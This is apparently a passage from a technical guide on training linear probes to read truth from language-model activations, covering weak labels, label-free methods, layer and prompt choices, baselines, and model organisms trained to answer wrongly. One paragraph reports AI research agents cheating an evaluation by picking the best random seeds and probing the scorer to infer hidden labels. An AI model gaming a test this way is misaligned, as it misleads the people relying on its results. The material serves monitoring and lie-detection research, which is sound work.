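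A team also needs to know how hard each case is for the model. Where it has the right answers, it can simply measure the model's accuracy. Kordi and colleagues used a more refined method from educational testing, item response theory. In its simplest form, the theory gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty d, and fits them to the results so that

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(d − θ))

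A question then counts as hard if even able models tend to miss it, whatever people think of it.

*No Answer Needed* trains a linear probe that reads only the question and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. This prediction could serve as a measure of difficulty for questions without known answers. The paper compares the probe with a classifier that reads a separate numerical summary of the question's text. The classifier did slightly better on trivia questions like those in the training set but lost much more accuracy on other datasets.

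Difficulty for people and difficulty for the model give four kinds of case:

| People label it reliably | The model holds the answer | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Train on it |
| Yes | No | Leave it out of training |
| No | Yes | Score it with the probe |
| No | No | Ignore the score, if the team can recognise the case |

As an example of the second row, suppose a labeller can look up a soldier's record in a local archive, but the model was never given any information about the soldier. The label is correct, but the model's activations don't contain the fact. Training the probe on many such cases pushes its weights towards other features that happen to match the labels.

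Difficulty itself might match the labels. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found that linear probes could read difficulty from the activations of several model families. If the true claims in a training set are mostly about famous people and the false ones about obscure people, a probe could score well by reading difficulty rather than truth. Including equal numbers of true and false claims at every level of difficulty fixes this.

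### Flawed labels on hard cases

Some tasks have no easy version close enough to the hard one. A team might then label the hard cases as well as it can and hope that the model's own knowledge corrects the mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied this by letting a small model play the part of the fallible human. They split each dataset in half and trained a weak supervisor on one half with correct answers. The supervisor then labelled the other half, mistakes included, and a much larger model, the student, trained on those labels. A second copy of the large model trained on correct answers to show what was possible. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

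PGR = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

A student that copied its supervisor would have a PGR of 0%, and one that matched a model trained on correct labels would have a PGR of 100%. On 22 language tasks, PGR was above 20% even for the weakest supervisors and often above 50% for the largest students. In chess, it fell from more than 40% when the gap between supervisor and student was small to nearly zero for the weakest supervisors. The task closest to judging a long safety report was predicting which answer a human rater would prefer, on the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward model. PGR on that task was usually about 10%.

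PGR makes results look better than the measure Hase and colleagues used, because its zero point is the weak supervisor's score rather than the untrained strong model's. Suppose the supervisor solves 40% of some puzzles, the strong model solves 60% without training and 55% after training on the supervisor's labels, and the ceiling model solves 80%. PGR is then 15 ÷ 40, or 0.375, even though the flawed labels made the strong model worse. Similarly, in chess, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without training.

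Burns, Izmailov and colleagues improved the language results by rewarding the student for trusting itself. In this method, the confidence loss, the student's training target is

(1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own verdict, rounded to 0 or 1

Say the supervisor gives a claim a 20% chance of being true and the student gives it 90%, which rounds to 1. With α = 0.75, the student's training target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, instead of the supervisor's mistaken 0.2. The cut-off for rounding adjusts so that half of each batch counts as true. This stops the student from calling everything true, but it assumes that the team knows roughly how many claims are true. For the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training.

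The paper also tested linear probes, training only a linear layer on each frozen model. The trends matched those for fine-tuning, but accuracy was lower. Averaged over a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained on correct labels reached 72%, compared with 82% for a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning on weak labels before fitting a probe with correct labels gave 78%. Even training on flawed labels had made the right answer easier for a linear probe to extract, but fine-tuning gives up the advantage of leaving the model unchanged.

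EleutherAI repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The group then used the weak labels to fit probes to the student's middle-layer activations, and tried using the probes to classify the test cases directly, to pick out suspicious labels for removal, and to supply new labels for training. All three methods mostly did worse than plain fine-tuning, although probes did better on a few datasets. The confidence loss helped on 16 of the 21 datasets, which is weak evidence of a general benefit (p = 0.135 for the average effect).

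Probes compare better with fine-tuning when the labels are clean. When Hase and colleagues trained on 160 correctly labelled questions of mixed difficulty, the probe and QLoRA were equally accurate on ARC, at 89.5%, and almost equal on MMLU, at 53.0% and 52.8%. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but they suggest that a probe loses the least accuracy relative to fine-tuning when its labels are few and correct.

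### Random and systematic mistakes

A small language model is a convenient substitute for a fallible human, but Burns, Izmailov and colleagues name two differences that could make their results too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they will find human mistakes easier to copy than the students found a small model's mistakes. The students had also read text by people who could do these tasks, which may have made the relevant knowledge unusually easy to draw out. The researchers tested this second concern with an image model that had learned without any labels, and so had no examples of people doing the task. They fitted a linear probe to its frozen activations using labels from AlexNet, an older image classifier that is right 56.6% of the time. The probe was right 64.2% of the time, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so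 it recovered about 40% of the gap.

The first difference matters more for probes, and the two-feature example from the discussion of the human simulator shows why. In that example, truth has strength b = 1 and belief has strength a = 2. If the team trains on hard cases in which people are wrong 40% of the time, and the labellers write down what they believe, a true claim that people disbelieve scores −3.8, even worse than the −3 from clean easy labels.

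Suppose instead that the mistakes are random: a clerk starts with the correct labels and flips 40% of them by accident. The labels are again 60% accurate. With a share q of random flips and a share p of disputed cases, the score of a disputed claim with truth value t becomes

score = (1 − 2q) × t × (b² − a²(1 − 2p))

With p = q = 0.4, this is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for a true claim, which has the correct sign. Random mistakes shrink both weights by the same factor, so the probe's direction is the same as it would be with correct labels. Training on disputed cases, which the easy set lacked, has turned that direction towards truth. But the signal is now a fifth as strong, so with noisy activations the team would need about 25 times as many examples to estimate the direction as precisely.

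Burns, Izmailov and colleagues saw the same contrast in real activations. They gave a weak probe only some of a model's features and let a student probe use all of them, so the student could copy the weak probe's mistakes exactly. The student was barely more accurate than the weak probe. When they replaced the weak probe's labels with equally accurate ones containing random mistakes, the student was much more accurate than its labels. In another test, they included the supervisor's label in every prompt, so a fine-tuned student could easily copy it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.05.

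Flawed hard labels are therefore a good choice when the mistakes come from haste, slips or a lack of records, but a poor one when labellers share a misconception. A team can get some idea of which kind of mistake it has by carefully working out the correct labels for a few dozen disputed cases, then checking whether labellers working separately made the same mistakes on them.

### AI agents that search for better methods

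In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better ways to use flawed labels. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. The task was to train a student model of four billion parameters to predict which of two chat answers people prefer, using labels from a model of half a billion.

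Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Several of their methods used the student's activations. One, with a PGR of 0.93, fitted a probe by contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It then gave little weight to training examples on which the probe and the weak label disagreed. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, scored examples partly by how well a probe could predict their weak labels, and trained only on the higher-scoring half. This kind of filtering had mostly failed when EleutherAI tried it. With human labels, it would also let through widely shared misconceptions, because they are easy to predict from the activations.

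The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems without design changes. Another worked on mathematics but failed on code, where it depended on the student's poor guesses. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it added half a point, which is within the noise.

Some agents also cheated by trying many random seeds and keeping the one that scored best. Some changed a single answer, submitted again, and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. Even agents that didn't cheat could submit as often as they liked to a service that scored answers against the correct labels, so those labels guided the search although no method trained on them directly. A team with a truly hard set has no such service, so it can use the methods the agents found but can't repeat the search on its own problem.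 In August 2026 Anthropic reported using such agents on ten known alignment failures, where tests can again measure success.

### No labels

If people do little better than chance on a task, their labels may not be worth collecting. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, let a pretrained model label the cases itself. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from the others. It gives every set a score:

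U = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The probabilities come from the model, which predicts each case's label given the other cases and their labels as examples. The contradictions are defined by simple rules, such as that two different answers to the same sum cannot both be right. Without these rules, the search could label every case "true", which would make the labels perfectly predictable but useless. The constant α balances the two parts.

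Checking every possible set is out of the question, so the search builds one up gradually:

1. Pick about eight cases and label them at random.
2. Pick another case, show the model all the labelled ones, and take the label it finds more likely.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations for that pair and keep the one with the highest U.
4. Keep the change if U has risen. If it has fallen, keep it only with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and as the search goes on.
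5. Repeat, sometimes returning to cases that already have labels, so that early mistakes can disappear.

In a test on 128 cases, this took an average of two to four rounds per case. Wen, Ankner and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the finished labels, but a team could fit a probe to them instead.

On GSM8K solutions, the method reached 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for training on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, it reached 90.9%, compared with 92.0%. For judging which of two chat answers is more helpful and harmless, it reached 68.0%, higher than the 65.5% for training on crowdsourced human labels. Contrast-consistent search, the earlier label-free method, reached 67%, 63% and 53% on the same three tasks.

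The clearest case for using no labels was a task that people do badly. Five annotators were given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to say which the man had written. Their labels never contradicted one another but were only 60% accurate on the test posts, so consistency among labels is poor evidence that people can do a task. Coherence maximisation reached 79.7%, close to the 80.5% reached with correct labels.

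Wen and colleagues also designed a task that the method could not solve, in which the "better" poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun. Mentioning the sun is not part of the model's concept of good poetry, and accuracy stayed at chance. A few labels would at least have specified what the team wanted. On TruthfulQA, by contrast, the search was only slightly more stable when it started from correct labels than from random ones. Labels seem to matter most when the model does not already have a prominent concept that matches the task.

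Human labels were also better on some tasks where people can check answers. In an experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet, a reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons with high-quality human labels was more accurate on average than one trained on the model's own labels. On two difficult test sets, the reward model trained on human labels reached 66% accuracy, while most of the others were close to chance. But 5,000 machine-made labels were 6% better than 512 human labels.

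*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats the pretrained model as a prior, a starting estimate of which sets of answers are plausible. A coherent set is one that is probable under the prior, so it has a short description, and preferring short descriptions guards against fitting chance patterns in the data. The theory predicts success when the prior is close to the process that generates the true answers. This condition is the weak point for a hard set, because if answers that match what people believe are as coherent under the prior as the true ones, nothing in the search favours the truth, and there are no verified labels to correct it. Later stress tests, including those in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes*, looked for such failures.

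Contradictions are also harder to find outside short questions. Two claims that put the same soldier in different branches of service clearly conflict, but for a long safety report, someone or something first has to work out which other statements would conflict with its conclusion. UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* lists this as an open question, along with whether checking consistency within groups of any fixed size is enough to make a model's answers consistent overall.

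### Comparing the sources on cases in between

The three sources can be combined. Verified easy labels can specify the concept the team means, and coherence can then help label the cases around them. To choose between combinations, a team needs some cases that are harder than its training set but can still be settled with enough effort. EleutherAI similarly concluded from its uneven results that somebody has to verify that a model has generalised in the right direction, using a better signal than ordinary human labels.

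For the service records, this could mean paying an archivist to trace 400 obscure people and keeping those cases out of training. The team can then fit one probe per source of labels and test them all on the same 400 cases. It should report each probe's accuracy as well as any recovered share, because accuracy can be measured more precisely. With 427 hard questions, the recovered share on StrategyQA was too uncertain to rule out zero, but an accuracy of 70% on that many questions has a standard error of about two percentage points.

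## Building the probe

Fitting a probe takes only a few lines of code, but the team must first decide how to word the claims, which activations to read and how to turn them into a score. Two probes that differ in these choices can be equally accurate on the easy set and still disagree on the hard one.

### Wording the prompt

The simplest input is the bare claim, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army." but the team can also ask the model whether the claim is correct. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi compared these options in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, using statements about cities, counting tasks and sums. They fitted one probe to activations from bare statements and another to activations from a prompt that began "Is the following correct?" and ended "Answer:". For simple facts, the two probes' directions were almost at right angles, but different wordings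 of the question gave similar directions.

Some control prompts help explain the shift. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference, but removing the word "Answer" brought the direction back close to that of the bare statement. Prompts of the same length that didn't ask for a judgement also moved the direction, but less. The direction therefore seems to shift mainly because the model is about to give a verdict.

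Asking the question also helped probes transfer between subjects. At layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on sums with one operation reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on city facts with bare statements and 1.0 with the question. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred weakly with bare statements but reached 0.96 with the question. The benefit was less consistent elsewhere. In the Gemma models the question helped on different tasks, and on some tasks it lowered the best score.

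Asking the model for a judgement is therefore a reasonable default, but a team should also try bare statements. Whichever form it chooses, it must use the same prompt for the easy and hard sets, because probes fitted to bare statements sometimes failed badly on activations from prompts that asked for a judgement.

Varying the wording within the training set can also hurt. When Mallen and colleagues replaced a single template with a random mixture of ten or more, the average share of the performance gap that their probes recovered on Mistral 7B fell from 0.63 to 0.41. Most of the loss came from probes fitted without labels. Putting the varied text inside one standard question raised the average back up to 0.61.

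### Picking the token

In most current language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole text. That makes the last token the natural place to probe a one-sentence claim. This token should be the same in every example. If some claims end in "Army" and others in "Marine Corps", the probe may pick up the name of the service. Ending every prompt with "Answer:" prevents this.

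For longer texts, a team can average the activations over all tokens. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared training a probe on Llama 3.3 70B's activations at the last token, on the average, and on every token as a separate example. They chose the average because it transferred best between five kinds of truth, including definitions, fiction and ethics. However, they tested every probe on averaged activations, which probably favoured the probes trained on averages.

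Averaging over a long safety report could also hide a serious flaw that takes up one sentence. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long inputs and multi-turn conversations. If the hard set consists of long reports, the training set should include texts of similar length.

### Picking the layer

Mallen and colleagues fit a probe at every layer and choose among them with the Earliest Informative Layer rule. A layer l counts as informative if

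AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5)

and the rule picks the earliest such layer. The AUROC comes from held-out cases of the same kind as the training cases. For example, if the best layer reaches 0.95, a layer needs at least 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.9275. With scores of 0.81, 0.93, 0.95 and 0.94 at layers 8, 12, 16 and 20, the rule picks layer 12, although layer 16 is slightly better on the easy cases.

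The rule gives up a little accuracy on easy cases because the last layers turn what the model has computed into the next word. If the model is about to write something false, late activations will reflect the false answer, and a probe that reads them may repeat it. Mallen and colleagues saw this in some late-layer probes.

In their 2022 work on finding truth without labels, Burns and colleagues saw a similar difference in UnifiedQA, a model with one part that reads the question and another that writes the answer. When they put several wrongly answered questions before the real one, a probe on the reading part stayed accurate, but the accuracy of a probe on the writing part fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

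But a layer can also be too early. In the experiments with cities, the probes that ranked negated facts backwards came from about layers 4 to 10 of 32, where simple facts were already easy to read. A probe that detected only whether Paris and France belong together would behave like this. The Earliest Informative Layer rule, applied to the simple facts alone, would choose one of these layers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a comparable failure, in which its standard validation procedure picked layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two published probes, which then did little better than chance on most tests. The main results use layers 22 and 36 instead.

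The remedy is to choose the layer whose probe performs best on cases that differ from the training cases. Ying and colleagues tested every fifth layer of Llama 3.3 70B by training probes on one kind of truth and measuring AUROC on the others, and chose layer 33 of 80. For the service records, a team could train probes on affirmative claims and choose the layer whose probe performs best on negated ones.

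The hard cases may also need a later layer than the easy ones. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of simple facts became readable in early layers, while the truth of sums and counts became readable much later. If the hard claims require the model to combine several facts, a layer chosen on single facts may come before the model has combined them.

### Contrast pairs and centring

A contrast pair is two versions of one input that differ only in the answer attached. For the service records, one version could be "Did Bruce Darnell serve in the United States Army? Yes" and the other the same question with "No". The team records the activations at the answer word in both versions, a⁺ for "Yes" and a⁻ for "No". Anything that depends only on the question, such as how famous the person is, has the same effect on both and largely cancels when the team subtracts one from the other.

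The same idea works for other labels. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* pairs each user request with one harmful and one harmless reply in most of its tests on harmful replies. A probe that reacts only to the topic of the request then scores at chance.

The two versions still differ in the answer word, and the activations usually encode that word much more strongly than truth. Centring removes this difference. The team computes the average activations μ⁺ of all "Yes" versions and μ⁻ of all "No" versions, and subtracts them:

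ã⁺ = a⁺ − μ⁺ and ã⁻ = a⁻ − μ⁻

Suppose the first of two activations is +10 for "Yes" and −10 for "No", and the second is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Here are two questions, one whose correct answer is yes and one whose correct answer is no:

| Correct answer | a⁺ | a⁻ | a⁺ − a⁻ | ã⁺ − ã⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (10, 1) | (−10, −1) | (20, 2) | (0, 2) |
| No | (10, −1) | (−10, 1) | (20, −2) | (0, −2) |

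The averages are (10, 0) and (−10, 0), so centring leaves only the truth feature. But if the correct answer to every question were yes, the averages would be (10, 1) and (−10, −1), and centring would remove the truth feature too. The training set therefore needs some questions whose correct answer is yes and some whose correct answer is no. A team that uses several templates should centre each one separately, as Burns and colleagues did.

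Centring removes only the difference the team knows about. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent remaining difference may not be knowledge. This matters most for probes trained without labels, which have little else to guide them.

### Fitting with labels

Three standard methods turn labelled activations into a weight vector w. In the formulas, w·a is the weighted sum of the activations, μ₁ is the average of the activations for the true examples, and μ₀ is the average for the false ones.

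**Logistic regression** converts the score into a probability,

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(w·a + b)))

and chooses w and b to minimise

−average of [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where y is 1 for true and 0 for false. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly.

**Difference in means** uses w = μ₁ − μ₀.

**Linear discriminant analysis** (LDA) uses w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. This matrix contains how much each activation varies and which activations vary together. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions in which the examples vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label.

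A two-dimensional example shows how difference in means and LDA differ. Two true claims have activations (5, 1) and (1, −1), and two false ones have (1, 2) and (−1, −2). The true claims average (3, 0) and the false ones (0, 0), so difference in means gives w = (3, 0) and ignores the second activation. Within each class, however, the two activations tend to rise and fall together. Measured around the class means and averaged over the four claims, each activation has a variance of 2.5, and their covariance is 2. LDA uses these values to get w = (3.33, −2.67). It subtracts part of the second activation because that activation helps predict the noise in the first.

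Logistic regression reaches a similar solution in small steps. The weights start at zero, and the first step moves them to (0.75, 0), the same direction as difference in means. These weights misclassify only the false claim (1, 2). Its large error makes the second weight negative, and the second step moves the weights to (0.77, −0.25), with b = −0.16. The table shows the resulting scores. For the first two methods, the cut-off of zero lies halfway between the class averages.

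| Claim | Difference in means | LDA | Logistic regression after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (5, 1) | 10.5 | 9 | 3.43 |
| True (1, −1) | −1.5 | 1 | 0.86 |
| False (1, 2) | −1.5 | −7 | 0.10 |
| False (−1, −2) | −7.5 | −3 | −0.43 |

Difference in means misclassifies one true claim, giving it the same score as a false one. LDA classifies all four claims correctly. After two training steps, logistic regression ranks every true claim above every false one, but one false claim is still just above the cut-off.

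LDA is harder to use in a real model. For 3,584 activations, Σ has more than six million distinct entries. With fewer examples than activations, Σ has no inverse unless the team adds a small constant to its diagonal. Ying and colleagues found that the activations they studied varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. In the remaining directions, small errors in estimating Σ can produce large weights.

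Logistic regression is usually a strong choice for new statements of the same kind as the training statements. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that logistic regression and the support vector machine, another linear classifier, were the most accurate, and that difference in means did reasonably well. Ying and colleagues also chose logistic regression, based on transfer between kinds of truth. However, Mallen and colleagues found that difference in means generalised better from easy to hard questions than the other linear classifiers did, possibly because it ignores correlations within the easy set, which may not hold in the hard set. Both methods take little compute, so it is practical to fit both and compare them.

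The strength of the penalty, λ, seems to matter less. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) fitted probes that predict whether an AI agent needs an outside tool, such as a search engine, and the results were stable for λ from 10 to 10,000.

### Fitting without labels

Contrast pairs also make it possible to fit a probe without labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced, looks for weights that treat the two versions of a question as opposites. The probe gives each centred version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". For each pair, the loss is

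(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. If it were the only term, the probe could output 0.5 for everything. The confidence term, on the right, is zero when either probability is zero, so on its own it would allow the probe to assign both versions zero probability of being true.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
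|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The search can get stuck in a poor solution, so Burns and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the result with the lowest loss. The final probability of "yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

The loss does not determine which side of the probe means true, because a probe that gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one has the same loss as the reversed probe. This is called the sign ambiguity. Burns and colleagues reported the better of the two accuracies, which requires the correct labels of the test set. A team with labelled easy cases can settle the sign without the test labels by reversing the weights if the AUROC on the easy cases is below 0.5.

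The principal-component method is simpler. It takes the centred difference dᵢ = ãᵢ⁺ − ãᵢ⁻ of each pair and chooses the direction along which these differences are largest:

w = the vector of length 1 that maximises the sum of (w·dᵢ)²

In the example with two questions, the centred differences (0, 2) and (0, −2) give w = (0, 1), the truth feature. The sign of w is again arbitrary, since (0, −1) fits just as well. Without centring, the differences would be largest along the answer-word feature, and the method would return (1, 0).

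Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time and the principal-component method 70.1%, compared with 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. A team that has clean easy labels should start with logistic regression on contrast pairs, which takes the activations of both versions as input. The label-free methods are still useful as a check, because if their direction disagrees with the labelled probe on many hard cases, at least one of them is tracking something other than truth.

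### Setting a threshold and calibrating

A raw score ranks claims but does not say how likely they are to be true. Platt scaling converts a score s into a probability,

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(αs + β)))

by fitting the two numbers α and β to labelled cases that the team kept out of training. With a positive α, the ranking stays the same, and so does the AUROC. A negative α reverses the probe, so this step can also settle the sign of a label-free probe.

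Probabilities that are accurate on the easy set can be badly wrong on the hard one. Suppose half of the easy claims are true but only a tenth of the hard ones are, and the two sets are otherwise alike. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. The overall odds that a claim is true are 1 to 1 in the easy set and 1 to 9 in the hard set, so the correct odds for the hard claim are 4 to 9, a probability of about 0.31. A team can make this correction only if it can estimate the share of true claims in the hard set. Other things usually differ too, such as how strongly the model encodes the answers, so it is better to fit α and β on cases of intermediate difficulty, such as the records the archivist traced, and to keep some of those records for the final test.

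The cut-off also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If false alarms are a serious problem, a team can choose a cut-off that flags a set share of harmless cases, say 1%, and report how many real problems the probe detects at that cut-off.

### Attention probes and non-linear probes

Averaging gives every token the same weight. An attention probe learns which tokens matter. It has two weight vectors, q and v, and scores a text with activations aₛ at each token s as

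score = sum over s of [e^(q·aₛ) ÷ (sum over all tokens r of e^(q·aᵣ))] × (v·aₛ)

The fraction is the weight of token s, and v·aₛ is its linear score. If one sentence in a long report contains the flaw, the probe can put most of its weight on that sentence's tokens.

Results with attention probes are mixed. In *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026), they raised accuracy at detecting truth from about 78% to 84%. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that they performed similarly to averaging with a linear probe in the ordinary case, where training and testing use the same model's activations. They did much worse when the researchers described each activation by its distance from reference points, a method that lets a probe trained on one model be used on another.

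Researchers also try small neural networks as probes, but a probe that flexible can learn the task itself. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, they were also less accurate than linear probes. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, offer a principle for deciding which probes to allow. Two models can give identical outputs while using different internal numbers. Lee and Kondor prove that, under standard conditions, the final-layer activations h and h′ of two such models must be related by

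h′ = Mh + c

where M is a matrix with an inverse and c is a fixed vector. A family of probes should be able to express the same readings in either set of numbers. Otherwise a property could look readable in one model and unreadable in its equivalent. Lee and Kondor also require the family to be shallow, meaning that every probe in it is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite list of functions. The only families that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are degree 1, and degree 2 adds products of pairs of activations.

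Some properties can't be detected reliably without products of pairs of activations. When a label depended on whether two hidden features were equal, a linear probe was right 50.1% of the time and a degree-2 probe 100%. Grammatical agreement between a subject and its verb has the same structure. On three small models, a linear combination of probe scores from the two words reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76, and a product of two weighted sums reached 0.90 to 0.96. A probe that included every product reached only 0.82 to 0.87 because it fitted chance patterns in the training data. With 3,584 activations, a probe that included every product would have about 6.4 million coefficients.

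The proof covers only the final layer, while truth probes usually read middle layers, where Lee and Kondor leave open which relations hold. It also restricts the family of probes but not how a team fits them. When M stretches some directions more than others, each claim's score stays the same under LDA but not under difference in means. So the theorem is a good reason to try a single product term before a neural network, but it doesn't show that any particular linear probe detects truth. Since a product term gives the probe more ways to fit the easy set, a team should keep it only if it helps on cases of intermediate difficulty.

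### How many labelled examples

A few hundred labels are often enough to train a probe. Across six models, probes that predict when an agent needs a tool reached an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.89 with 90 examples, and between 0.89 and 0.96 with 900.

The number of training examples a probe needs depends mostly on how varied the concept is. *Coverage, Not Difficulty* trained probes on 10 to 590 machine-written conversations for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply is harmful, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. On Gemma 3 27B, with prompts that described the kinds of conversation in the test, the high-stakes probes stopped improving at 110 to 170 examples. The instruction probes needed at least 350, and two of the four were still improving at 590.

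For all three concepts, 7 to 11 examples of one kind of conversation typically gave half of the possible improvement on that kind. The concepts differed in how well training on one kind carried over to the others. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes situation scored 0.98 on the others, but the equivalent score for instruction following was 0.80. A reply can fail to follow an instruction by refusing without justification or by contradicting a document, and examples of one failure do little to help a probe detect the other.

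A team can run this test on its own easy set by training the probe on one kind of claim and testing it on the others. If transfer is poor, the team should collect some examples of every kind instead of more examples of the same kind. If the hard set contains a kind that nobody can label, adding easy examples of other kinds may not help.

For some labels, one class is rare. A developer may have thousands of examples of an AI system behaving well and only a handful of it behaving badly. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether extra negative examples help when positives are scarce, using spam emails and dishonest answers. They trained on 1 to 10 positives, with either an equal number of negatives or all the negatives they had (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). The extra negatives raised the average AUROC of the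 five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the benefit almost disappeared.

When they applied the spam probes to text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised AUROC by only 0.012 and slightly reduced the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. The extra negatives are therefore worth including, but they don't reliably improve transfer. The team should also give the rare class more weight in the loss, as Tyagi and Heimersheim did for their linear probes.

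They also had a language model write additional positive examples. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because the probes began to detect the language model's style. A handful of examples may not be enough for a concept subtler than spam, which is simple for a modern model.

### Baselines

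A high score means little until the team knows what simpler methods would achieve on the same cases. Every probe should face at least three of them:

| Baseline | How to build it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | Compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after the same prompt | Whether the probe adds anything to the model's own answer |
| Random probe | Draw weights at random, fix the sign on the easy set, and repeat many times | Whether almost any direction would have worked |
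| Text classifier | Fit logistic regression to word counts, length and negation, without the model | Whether the wording alone gives the answer away |

The first baseline, asking the model directly, needs a fair cut-off between "yes" and "no" because models often favour one answer word whatever the question. Burns and colleagues chose the cut-off so that half of the answers came out as "yes", which suited their balanced datasets. This raised the baseline's average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. Without the correction, CCS would have appeared to beat the baseline by 8.4 points instead of 4.0. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* adds a version of this baseline that gives the model example questions with random labels, which show it the format without teaching it the answers.

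The random probe matters because fixing the sign alone gives a random direction an advantage. Mallen and colleagues drew ten million random probes and found that directions with a reasonably good AUROC were fairly common. A trained probe should therefore beat nearly all random probes, not just their average.

The text classifier guards against accidental clues, such as false claims in the training set mentioning the Marine Corps more often than true ones do. *How High Is 0.6?* includes a classifier of this kind as its wording-only baseline.

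The team can also fit a probe with correct labels on some of the intermediate cases and test it on the rest, to estimate the best result a probe of that type could reach. If the estimate is high and the probe trained on easy cases falls well short of it, the answer is readable, but training on easy cases did not produce a probe that reads it well. If the estimate is low, better easy labels are unlikely to help, and the team should try another prompt, token or layer.

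## Testing the probe on models trained to give wrong answers

A probe would be most useful when a model represents the right answer internally but gives a wrong one. Cases of intermediate difficulty show how well a probe works on harder questions, but they don't test this situation. Researchers can create it deliberately by fine-tuning a model to answer correctly in some contexts and wrongly in others, using questions whose answers they know. They then train a probe only on easy questions from the contexts where the model answers correctly, and test it on hard questions from the contexts where it answers wrongly.

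The model's output matches the correct answer on the training questions, so the probe could learn to read either. The two differ on the test questions, so the probe's scores there show which one it learned. Researchers call models built for such tests "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of other species.

### Alice, Bob and 96 fine-tuned models

The founding experiment is by Mallen and colleagues, who assembled 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers. Each dataset has a measure of difficulty and two sets of labels. One set is correct, and the other follows a flawed but fairly plausible rule. Five of the datasets show the range:

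| Question | Flawed rule | What makes a question hard |
|---|---|---|
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Yes if it is the region's largest city | The city is small |
| Is this city in the Northern hemisphere? | Yes if its longitude is above zero | The city is small |
| Did this person write this book? | Yes if the first name is right | The book has few reader ratings |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Look only for negation words in the second sentence | Other language models find it hard |
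| Is this sum correct? | Yes if the result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one | The smaller number is large |

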